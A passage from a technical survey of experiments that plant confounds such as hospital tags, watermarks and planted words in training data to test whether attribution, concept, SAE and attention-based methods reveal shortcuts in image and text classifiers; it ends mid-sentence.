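When a saliency map highlights the corner of a real X-ray, nobody knows for certain whether the model relies on that corner. Researchers can plant a confound themselves so that they know what a correct explanation should show. These experiments measure how often explanations mislead in practice, while the impossibility theorems for attribution cover only worst cases.

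The researchers add a mark to the training images of one class and train a model on them. They train a second model on data without the mark, or with a mark that doesn't predict the class. They then use behavioral tests to confirm that only the first model relies on the mark, apply an interpretability method to both models, and check whether the results differ.

Behavioral tests are necessary because a model can ignore a planted mark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such a test, in which some of the training pictures of dogs had a patch pasted on. As the share of dog pictures with the patch grew, the model misclassified more ships with the patch and more dogs without it.

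### Hand X-rays with a tag, stripes or a blurred background

Several later studies respond to experiments by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (the bone-age task), to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In each experiment, they planted one of three confounds in the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The bone-age networks learned from 12,282 X-rays to choose between five stages, and the class with the confound was pre-puberty.

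Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance on a confound with a spurious score. If a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. They counted a network as confounded if it scored above 0.85 for one of the confounds, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three confounds and every class. The score comes from adding a confound to the image and checking whether the prediction changes, so the explanations were graded against the results of a behavioral test.

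They then compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known confound | Confounded network, image with the confound | An ideal map that highlights only the confound | High |
| Unknown confound ("cause for concern") | Confounded network, image without the confound | Normal network, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the confound | Confounded network, same image | Low |

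A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. For saliency maps, all of these measures use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

They tested four attribution methods. One of them, guided backpropagation, works like the input gradient but passes only positive signals back through the network. These are the results for bone age:

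| Confound and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
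| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods located the tag in confounded networks. Methods that score individual pixels can find the tag easily because it is small and has sharp edges, and because changing its pixels changes the network's answer.

But the methods also highlighted the tag in normal networks, even though it rarely changed those networks' answers. So a developer who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the network relies on it. This is probably partly because some methods respond to sharp edges in almost any network. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods like guided backpropagation barely depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. A normal network may also respond slightly to the tag without changing its answer, and the spurious score would not measure that response.

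The maps for blur barely resembled the ideal map. Blur is a lack of detail across the whole background, so the evidence is in how similar neighbouring pixels are, and no single pixel contributes much. Even if a map correctly highlighted the background, a viewer could not tell from it that the model relied on the background's sharpness.

The results for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal it. The guided backpropagation results support this, because the maps of confounded and normal networks were nearly the same, with a similarity score of 0.75. But the other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' standard, so those maps did differ. Maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ as much, but the measures don't include that comparison. A developer with only one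 network also has no normal network to compare it with.

#### Concept scores and influence rankings

For the concept scores, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues computed scores for these parts and for the planted confounds. The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. A statistical test of the scores for the hand parts alone found no difference between confounded and normal networks, so a developer who didn't think to test for a tag would have had no reason to suspect one. However, concept scores produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

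Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

Influence rankings did better on blur. For all three confounds, when the test image contained the confound, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network was confounded than if it was not. However, someone has to choose a test image with the confound and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common, which is difficult without already suspecting the confound. A user study in the same paper found that people had trouble detecting confounds they had not been told about.

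A common quality check for influence rankings made the confounded networks look better. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. Planting a tag in one class can raise this share because it gives the images of that class another feature in common.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations contain any information about a confound, even if a person wouldn't notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a confounded network.

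The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class. For each confound, they trained 100 confounded and 100 clean networks. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 networks of each, and tested it on explanations of the remaining 60. The classifier's test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is chance.

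| Images and confound | Integrated gradients | Influence ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The saliency maps for 3D shapes gave scores of at least 0.98 even for images that neither contained the confound nor belonged to its class, so learning a shortcut seems to change how a network processes unrelated images too. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person to the confound.

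This result is more hopeful than the one for bone age, but it would be hard for a developer to use. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks already known to be confounded or not, and all of the confounded ones had the same confound. A hospital with one suspicious model has no such collection, and to build one it would need to know which confound to plant.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In a test with artificial explanations, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known confound, close to the ideal maps' 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had reported almost no similarity between random images. The index therefore probably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled, and the rule of thumb for interpreting it may not apply across experiments.

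*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes a way to use such differences with far fewer networks. The method was designed for confounds that people can't see, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. It compares the suspect network with two others, one trained on data in which sex does not predict the diagnosis and one trained to predict sex. It divides each image into regions, ranks them by importance for each network and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. If the suspect network's ranking correlates more strongly with the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking does, the suspect network may be using sex as a shortcut. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly sex predicted the label in the training data. The method needs a record of the suspected confound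 and enough data to train a balanced network, and its evidence is only correlational.

### Chest X-rays and tissue slides with planted marks

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about saliency maps. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom of the image. The mark appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays and in none of the negative ones. The test images had the same proportions, so the AUC rose towards 1 as the confound became more common, and the most confounded networks would have looked best on a held-out test.

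Sun and colleagues measured sensitivity, the fraction of the mark's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. For example, if a mark covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. They also compared the attribution maps for each X-ray with and without the mark. The two maps should differ if the mark changed the diagnosis.

Of the five methods tested on a standard network, SHAP was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. The paper's explanation is that this version of SHAP scores patches of the image, and a small tag usually fits inside a patch. Guided backpropagation did poorly, with similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the mark.

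The best overall results came from Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable. It first draws a map for each disease, then uses a simple classifier to make its diagnosis from the maps. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a later experiment with a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" planted in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The text was legible in the network's summary image for that disease, so a user could have seen it without choosing a particular X-ray to examine. This is promising for detecting unknown confounds, but the approach requires using Attri-Net from the start.

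Sun and colleagues examined only X-rays on which adding the mark flipped the diagnosis. The mark therefore mattered for every image, but they did not test whether the maps also highlight marks that do not affect the diagnosis. This selection complicates the criticism of guided backpropagation. Even a network trained without the mark can change its diagnosis because the mark is unfamiliar, and highlighting the mark is then correct.

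#### Attention maps in pathology

*Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues, 2024) adapted this design to microscope slides. A slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. The network gives each tile an attention weight, which determines how much the tile contributes to the diagnosis. Pathologists can view these weights as a map.

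The researchers used 399 lymph node slides and planted the words "Clever Hans", blur or a red pen line in tiles from slides with cancer. They counted an attention map as successful if marked tiles were more common among the 20% of tiles with the most attention than on the slide as a whole. For example, if 30% of all tiles had pen marks, a map would succeed if 31% of its top tiles had them. This criterion is lenient, since a pathologist would hardly notice such a small difference on the map.

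As the researchers marked more tiles or more slides, the networks' AUC generally rose, and the attention maps focused more on the marked tiles. When few slides had marks, the maps picked out the planted words much more reliably than blur or pen lines. Blur changed the attention maps a lot, perhaps because the network can get little information from a blurred tile. Blur may be easier to find on these slides than on the hand X-rays, because an attention map only has to pick out whole blurred tiles. Albuquerque and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, examined only cases in which the marks changed the diagnosis.

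#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies tested.

| Study | Images examined | Who or what judges the explanation | Tests for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | With and without the confound | A similarity index and human users | Yes |
| Cardozo and colleagues | With and without the confound | A classifier trained on networks with the same confound | Indirectly, by including clean networks |
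| Sun and colleagues | Only those whose diagnosis the mark flips | A comparison with the mark's known location | No |

Sun and colleagues show that some maps can locate a mark already known to matter. This is consistent with the finding that maps often fail to reveal an unknown confound. Adebayo and colleagues also didn't test SHAP or Attri-Net, the methods that did best on the chest X-rays. Both studies found that guided backpropagation often highlights a tag whether or not the network learned to use it.

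Some maps can still give clues to a confound on images without it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures in which every image of an automobile had a small white square in its top left corner. On test images without the square, the brightest point of the input-gradient map fell in that corner 56% of the time. For Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's later layers, the figure was 92%. A bright spot in an empty corner might well make a developer suspicious. But this confound was unusually easy to find because the square appeared on every automobile image, always in the same place.

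### Watermarks that predict nothing

In the most thorough test for false alarms, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted the same watermark in three ways. They started with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a translucent logo near the top of some of them. In the confounded training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced data, half of each had it, so it did not predict the animal. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each type of data and tested them on all three types, with these average AUCs:

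| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had the highest held-out score, 0.92, but their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three tests.

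The researchers then applied five attribution methods to each test photograph, with and without the watermark. The methods included integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or about 12%, so if it receives 24% of the total importance, this ratio is about 2.

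The ratio was around 2 on photographs with the watermark and around 1 on those without it, regardless of the training data. It was highest for networks trained without watermarks. If attribution showed what a network had learned, the ratio should have been high for confounded networks and much lower for the others.

Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains. Suppose confounded networks have a ratio of 2.1 with the watermark and 1.0 without it, while balanced networks have 1.9 and 1.0. The watermark's presence explains 98% of the variation, and the training data explain 1%. The real ratios also varied from photograph to photograph, so the shares were lower. Across all three types of training data, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded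 or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was slightly higher for confounded networks. This difference was statistically significant but far too small to help someone looking at a single map.

The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. To find out whether edges or brightness mattered more, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But three of the five methods now generally assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it.

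This can happen with integrated gradients, for example. With a baseline of 0, the method multiplies each pixel's value by the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel. If a white pixel has a value of 1, a dark pixel has a value of 0.1, and the slope is 0.02 for both, their scores are 0.02 and 0.002. In the reversed encoding, the white pixel has a value of 0, so its score is 0 however much the network depends on it.

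A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter photographs, whether or not brightness predicted the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded differently when brightness was a confound.

#### Limits of the watermark study

Watermarks influenced the output of even the networks trained without them, which had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary photographs but 0.85 on the confounded ones. An attribution map can therefore correctly highlight a watermark that affects one prediction and still mislead a viewer who takes this as a sign of a learned shortcut.

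The researchers also ignored the sign of each score. In a confounded network, the watermark should push the answer towards "dog", so keeping the signs might have separated the networks better. Putting the watermark on all the dogs and none of the cats might also have produced a larger difference. The study tested one type of network with default settings, and it did not include LIME, Grad-CAM or the patch-based version of SHAP that did well on chest X-rays.

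Methods that score whole concepts instead of pixels may be less affected by brightness. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests one such method on networks trained with a planted shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%. As the networks relied more on the shortcut, the method gave less importance to the real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. Three versions of a competing concept method did not track reliance consistently.

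#### What this means for earlier case reports

Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of attribution, because a bright or sharply outlined confound would probably stand out in the map whether or not the model used it. Their main example is the horse classifier with the copyright tag. They used the same relevance propagation settings as the original study and got maps that highlighted the watermark even in networks that had never learned to use one. The map alone is therefore weak evidence that the horse classifier relied on its tag, although it may well have done so.

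The reports on COVID-19 and skin cancer are more reliable. A saliency map might highlight bright laterality markers even in a network that ignores them, but neither DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap nor Winkler and colleagues' test with real ink depends on a saliency map. The watermark study may also help explain why saliency maps distinguished Pfau and colleagues' two skin classifiers less clearly than a partial-input test did.

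The Alzheimer's study by Tinauer and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem, because the brain outline that their relevance maps highlighted is also the sharpest edge in the scan, and they had no counterfactual edit to check the maps against. The evidence from ChromBPNet is less vulnerable, because DNA letters have no brightness and a behavioral test confirmed the result.

### Planted words

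Text allows a more exact test because researchers can define a shortcut as one or two specific words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, two words determined it together, and in a third, the label depended on which of two words came first.

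They mixed these examples into the ordinary training data, making each dataset 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. These models all scored at least 99.7% on new examples with the shortcut, while models trained without it scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a held-out test would have shown little sign of the problem.

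The researchers then checked how many of the shortcut words each attribution method ranked at the top. For short film reviews, the shares were:

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
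| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but score them differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3, 0.1) for a shortcut word and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for an ordinary one. The means are 0.03 and 0.2, so the ordinary word ranks higher, because the shortcut word's large positive and negative values cancel. The lengths (the square root of the sum of squares) are 4.2 and 0.35, so the shortcut word ranks higher.

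A method that works for one model can therefore fail for another, and a small technical choice can determine whether it finds the shortcut. Before searching for real shortcuts, a developer could choose a method by planting a similar one in a copy of the training data. However, Bastings and colleagues tested only whether methods find words that matter, not whether they highlight the same words in models that ignore them. Even a perfect ranking of two words would not reveal that their order determines the label.

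In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a planted shortcut through the language model GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, they replaced the actor's name with a random one and recorded the activations. They then ran the original review, inserting the recorded activations into one component at a time. A few attention heads in the last layers mattered most. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where the model gives its answer, and these heads read information about the name that early layers had added.

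The researchers checked this in reverse by giving the model positive reviews with a random name and inserting the bad actor's activations along the path they had found. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained the bad actor's name. The path accounted for a little over half of the drop caused by the name, and the rest must have come through other parts of the model. Switching off the heads greatly reduced the influence of the names and had little effect on the rest of the classification.

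This is stronger evidence of reliance than a saliency map, but the researchers had to know beforehand which name to replace. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore also developed an attribution method that traces the decisions of individual heads back to words in the input, and they report that it detects shortcuts effectively.

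## Experiments that search for confounds nobody has named

Swapping a laterality marker or computing a concept score can confirm a suspected confound, but only after someone has thought of the marker or concept. Other methods sort through a model's explanations, features or components to produce a short list of candidates. A person or a language model then classifies each candidate as a confound or not.

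### Clustering attribution maps

Nobody can study thousands of saliency maps one by one. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into a few groups:

1. Compute an attribution map for each image, usually within one class.
2. Measure how much each pair of maps differs.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look at the images in each group and judge whether the model has a good reason to treat them differently from the rest.

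For the horse classifier, most maps might highlight the animal, while a small group all highlight the same corner. Anyone who looks at the images in that group will notice the copyright tag. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) credits SpRAy with uncovering photographers' watermarks in this way, but notes that it works only for confounds that appear in much the same place in every image.

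Clark and colleagues found that relevance maps can highlight a watermark that a network never learned to use, so a group of similar maps is also weak evidence that the network relies on what they highlight. A developer can use SpRAy to choose which images to look at, but would need something like a counterfactual edit to find out whether the watermark changes the network's answer.

### Reveal2Revise

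Relevance propagation gives a score to every internal unit as well as to every pixel. Pahde and colleagues cluster these internal scores, which depend less on where a cue appears in the image. They build this into Reveal2Revise, a framework that combines the search for artifacts with a repair:

1. Find images that the network handles unusually, or internal units that it uses unusually, and have a person decide which of them reflect an artifact.
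2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the artifact. As with concept scores, this gives a direction h.
3. Make the network depend less on h, either by fine-tuning it with a penalty or by deleting the part of the activations that lies along h.
4. Test the network again.

The 2025 version also speeds up the labelling. Each image gets a score s(x) = h · a(x), where a(x) is the image's activations. Annotators check the highest-scoring images, correct their labels, refit h to them and repeat. A relevance map computed for s, rather than for the diagnosis, then shows where the artifact is in the image.

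The researchers tested the framework on four medical collections.

| Data | Artifacts already present | Planted artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of skin lesions | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | A black circle, as if seen through a microscope |
| Images of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | A timestamp |
| Chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | None studied | Static noise at the start of one channel |

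In a melanoma network, clustering ordinary saliency maps grouped the images with a black circle but left the images with rulers scattered among the others. Clustering the internal scores isolated both groups. When the researchers clustered internal units instead of images, they found units that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

No single variant found every artifact. The added brightness was hard to find among the units but easy to find among the images. The timestamp and the static noise were not always outliers, perhaps because a strong shortcut can become the network's normal way of reaching a diagnosis. A search for outliers is therefore least suited to the strongest shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues report that at least one variant detected each artifact, but they had planted about half of the artifacts and knew most of the others from earlier research, so they had a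 good idea of what to look for.

The labelling step worked well. The highest-scoring skin images without a "ruler" label and X-rays without a "pacemaker" label did contain the artifact. But the best layer varied. For pacemakers, directions from later layers worked, while those from early layers failed.

Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge the outliers, because a network may treat some patients differently for a rare but valid reason. The repair can also do damage if, for example, the network encodes the colours of a melanoma together with natural variation in skin tone, because suppressing one would then weaken the other. The last step can be a behavioral test, in which a tester checks the result by cutting out a located artifact and pasting it onto clean images.

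### Switching off features in a text classifier

A sparse autoencoder provides another list of candidate confounds. Samuel Marks and colleagues used one in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits. They trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well using either gender or profession.

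The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the answer and kept the most influential ones. A person then read the text that activated each feature and switched off the features they judged unrelated to the profession.

Suppose the classifier adds up the contributions of its features and predicts "nurse" if the total is positive and "professor" otherwise. For a female professor, female pronouns contribute 3 and university teaching contributes −2, so the total is 1 and the prediction is wrong. Switching off the pronoun feature changes the total to −2, and the classifier correctly predicts "professor". The person who switches it off doesn't need gender labels, but does need to know that pronouns don't determine whether someone is a nurse.

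Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on balanced data that included male nurses and female professors. The original classifier's predictions matched gender more closely than profession, and switching off the irrelevant features restored much of its accuracy on profession.

This judgement is unusually easy because a pronoun is obviously irrelevant to the job. Goodfire's researchers also examined the SAE features behind a diagnosis, but could not tell whether the fragment-length features in Pleiades reflected Alzheimer's disease or how the blood was handled. SAE features also do not always give a usable account of what a model does, and SAEs have performed poorly when researchers used them to recover a model's decision rule.

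### Chest drains and pneumothorax

An SAE can have thousands of features, too many for a radiologist to interpret. Wesp, Holland and colleagues tested whether a model that processes images and text could describe them (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, 2026). They trained SAEs on two image models using 909,873 CT and MRI images, and selected the 100 features from each that corresponded most cleanly to particular organs. MedGemma 27B described each feature from five images that activated it strongly, along with data such as the body part and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma received the same images and had to pick the right description out of five.

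It ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3, a general image model, and for 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, a medical one. Guessing would have given about 20. But the test didn't include a confound, and an accurate description can still miss one. If a feature responds to one hospital's scanner, and that hospital mostly scans abdomens, both runs might produce the description "CT of the abdomen".

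In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire used a language model to judge features as well as name them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray and is one of the shortcuts that Zech and colleagues had warned about.

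The researchers made this confound as strong as possible. Of the 1,152 training X-rays, half showed both pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. They then ran this procedure:

1. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the activations of RAD-DINO, a released chest X-ray model whose weights they kept frozen.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated the training X-rays with pneumothorax from those without.
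3. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, described what each feature highlighted and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a shortcut. The researchers kept features that scored at least 8.
4. They used these features to rank a pool of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40% and took the average difference between their activations as the shortcut's direction, v.
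5. They trained a diagnostic classifier with a penalty for depending on v.

Twenty-four features passed when the prompt was used to check for features marking a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 38 passed when a more general version was used to check for any cue that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax. The 38 included features for the path of a chest drain, the leads of a heart monitor, text along the top of the image and black padding at its edge.

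#### How the penalty breaks the tie

The linear classifier computes a score w · z + b, where z is the X-ray's activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. In the simplest version, the penalty is λ(w · v)², where λ sets its strength.

Suppose z contains two numbers, one for the collapsed lung and one for the drain. In the training data, both are 1 or both are 0. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore give identical answers on every training case, so their ordinary training loss is the same. The drain's direction is v = (0, 1), so the penalties are 0, λ and 4λ. With the penalty added, (2, 0), which uses only the lung, has the lowest loss of the three.

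The test set had four groups of 25 patients, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. It was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when the same kind of classifier was trained on data in which drains did not predict pneumothorax. With the language model's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. The general prompt worked about as well as the one about tubes, and eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains enter from different sides and at different angles.

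One patient changes a group's result by four percentage points, so a small lead over 56.0% means little. The improvement over ordinary training is more convincing, but 56.0% is still poor for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

#### Where drain labels still came in

The language model never saw the drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the pool of 600 X-rays, which had 150 patients for each combination of disease and drain. They also chose the settings, including the number of directions, on a validation set balanced with drain labels.

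Step 4 needs the balanced pool because it compares X-rays with the same diagnosis. In the training data, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, so there were none without drains to compare them with. A hospital whose whole archive had this problem could still use steps 1 to 3 to list suspicious features, but it couldn't repeat the repair as described. Hospitals that do have a balanced pool could train on it directly instead.

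The choice of confound also helped the language model. Radiologists have written about chest drains as a shortcut for years, and even the general prompt asked the model to look for medical equipment. Nobody has shown that the model would recognise a confound missing from the medical literature, such as the texture left by one scanner's software.

### Concepts that go together

In a real collection, several candidate confounds may be correlated with one another and with the disease. If half the melanoma images in an audit have a black microscope circle, a probe trained to find the circle may partly succeed by detecting melanoma. The circle then looks important even in a network that does not use it.

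Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to divide the credit among correlated concepts. Their method asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the others:

1. Label a few hundred held-out cases with every available concept, such as sex, age and scanner settings, and with the outcome that the model is meant to predict.
2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. Remove this pair and repeat on what is left, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
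3. Divide the variation that each pair explains among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight goes first and receives everything it shares with the others.
4. Add up the shares for each concept and report the remainder as unexplained.

Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variation in a layer, income alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 42%. Separate scores would suggest that both matter. If sex has the larger weight, ICON credits it with 40%, credits income with the remaining 2%, and reports 58% as unexplained. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it is a convention and doesn't show which variable the network uses. If the network used income, and sex merely had the larger weight, the rule would hide the true shortcut.

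The researchers first tested ICON on computer-generated images for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON's errors at the last two layers before the output were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output itself, an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

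They then trained ten skin cancer networks, adding the microscope circle to anywhere from 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in the training data. As the share rose, ICON's score for the circle at the output grew from about 0% to 43%. To test for false alarms, they audited the network trained without the circle on data in which the circle increasingly coincided with melanoma. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's rose to as much as 12%.

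#### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also audited two brain scan models with unknown shortcuts. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a probe also gave high scores to several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on a subsample in which sex did not predict drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, although the smaller training set may account for some of the drop.

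The other model estimated a person's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the model's output to true age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined, including the date of the scan. The probe ranked employment status and sex highly, but both could just be correlated with age. In separate statistical tests that accounted for age, the model's output still depended on three of the concepts: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON also ranked these three highest after age. The effects were small, but a minor technical confound would be expected to produce a dependence on the date of the scan.

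ICON can't discover a concept missing from its list. About 22% of the variation in the age model's output remained unexplained, which could mean the list lacked an important concept or the network encodes a listed one in a way a linear method can't detect. The researchers recommend running further tests, for example on data from a new source, to check any concept ICON picks out.

### An attention head that finds text on X-rays

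In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a network's components without a list of concepts to look for. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, and its attention heads determine how much information flows from each patch to the rest of the network. The researchers studied ViT-Base/16, a widely used vision transformer trained on everyday photographs. It has 144 attention heads and divides an image into 196 patches.

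On a chest X-ray, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%, and equal attention to every patch would give 0.5%. The researchers looked at the patch and found the text "D CLINO" in the corner of the X-ray.

They then ran 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection through the network. In 123 of them, the head's attention to the top left corner was at least twice its attention to the centre. To check whether the text was responsible, they filled in the corner with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in these images and did not rise in the other 77. This is good evidence that the head responds to the text or to its contrast with the background.

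A head favouring the corner isn't evidence that a diagnosis depends on the text there. To test whether it does, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the X-rays on which the head favoured the corner and for 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

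The researchers conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that internal analysis can find shortcuts that behavioral tests can't. The results are equally consistent with redundancy, as in the small network with two copies of the hospital tag, and with a classifier that doesn't use the text at all. The researchers chose the two extra heads because the heads' attention was concentrated, without showing that they read text. They also found the main head in a network that had never been trained to diagnose anything, so that head may simply respond to sharp contrast in any picture.

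A behavioral test could have distinguished the two explanations. The researchers already had X-rays with the text filled in, but they reported only how the attention changed. They could have given the same images to the diagnostic network. A change in its diagnoses would have shown that it relied on the text, even if the information followed many paths. Without this result, the head is evidence that a model encodes something, but not that behavioral tests missed a shortcut.

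### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure each image patch's effect on the output directly. They remove each of the 196 patches in turn, run the network on the other 195, and record how much its confidence in the correct class falls. A vision transformer can process an incomplete set of patches, so they don't have to fill the gap with grey or black, which could itself change the output.

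The method then compares patches inside and outside a box that a person has drawn around the object. One of its two scores is

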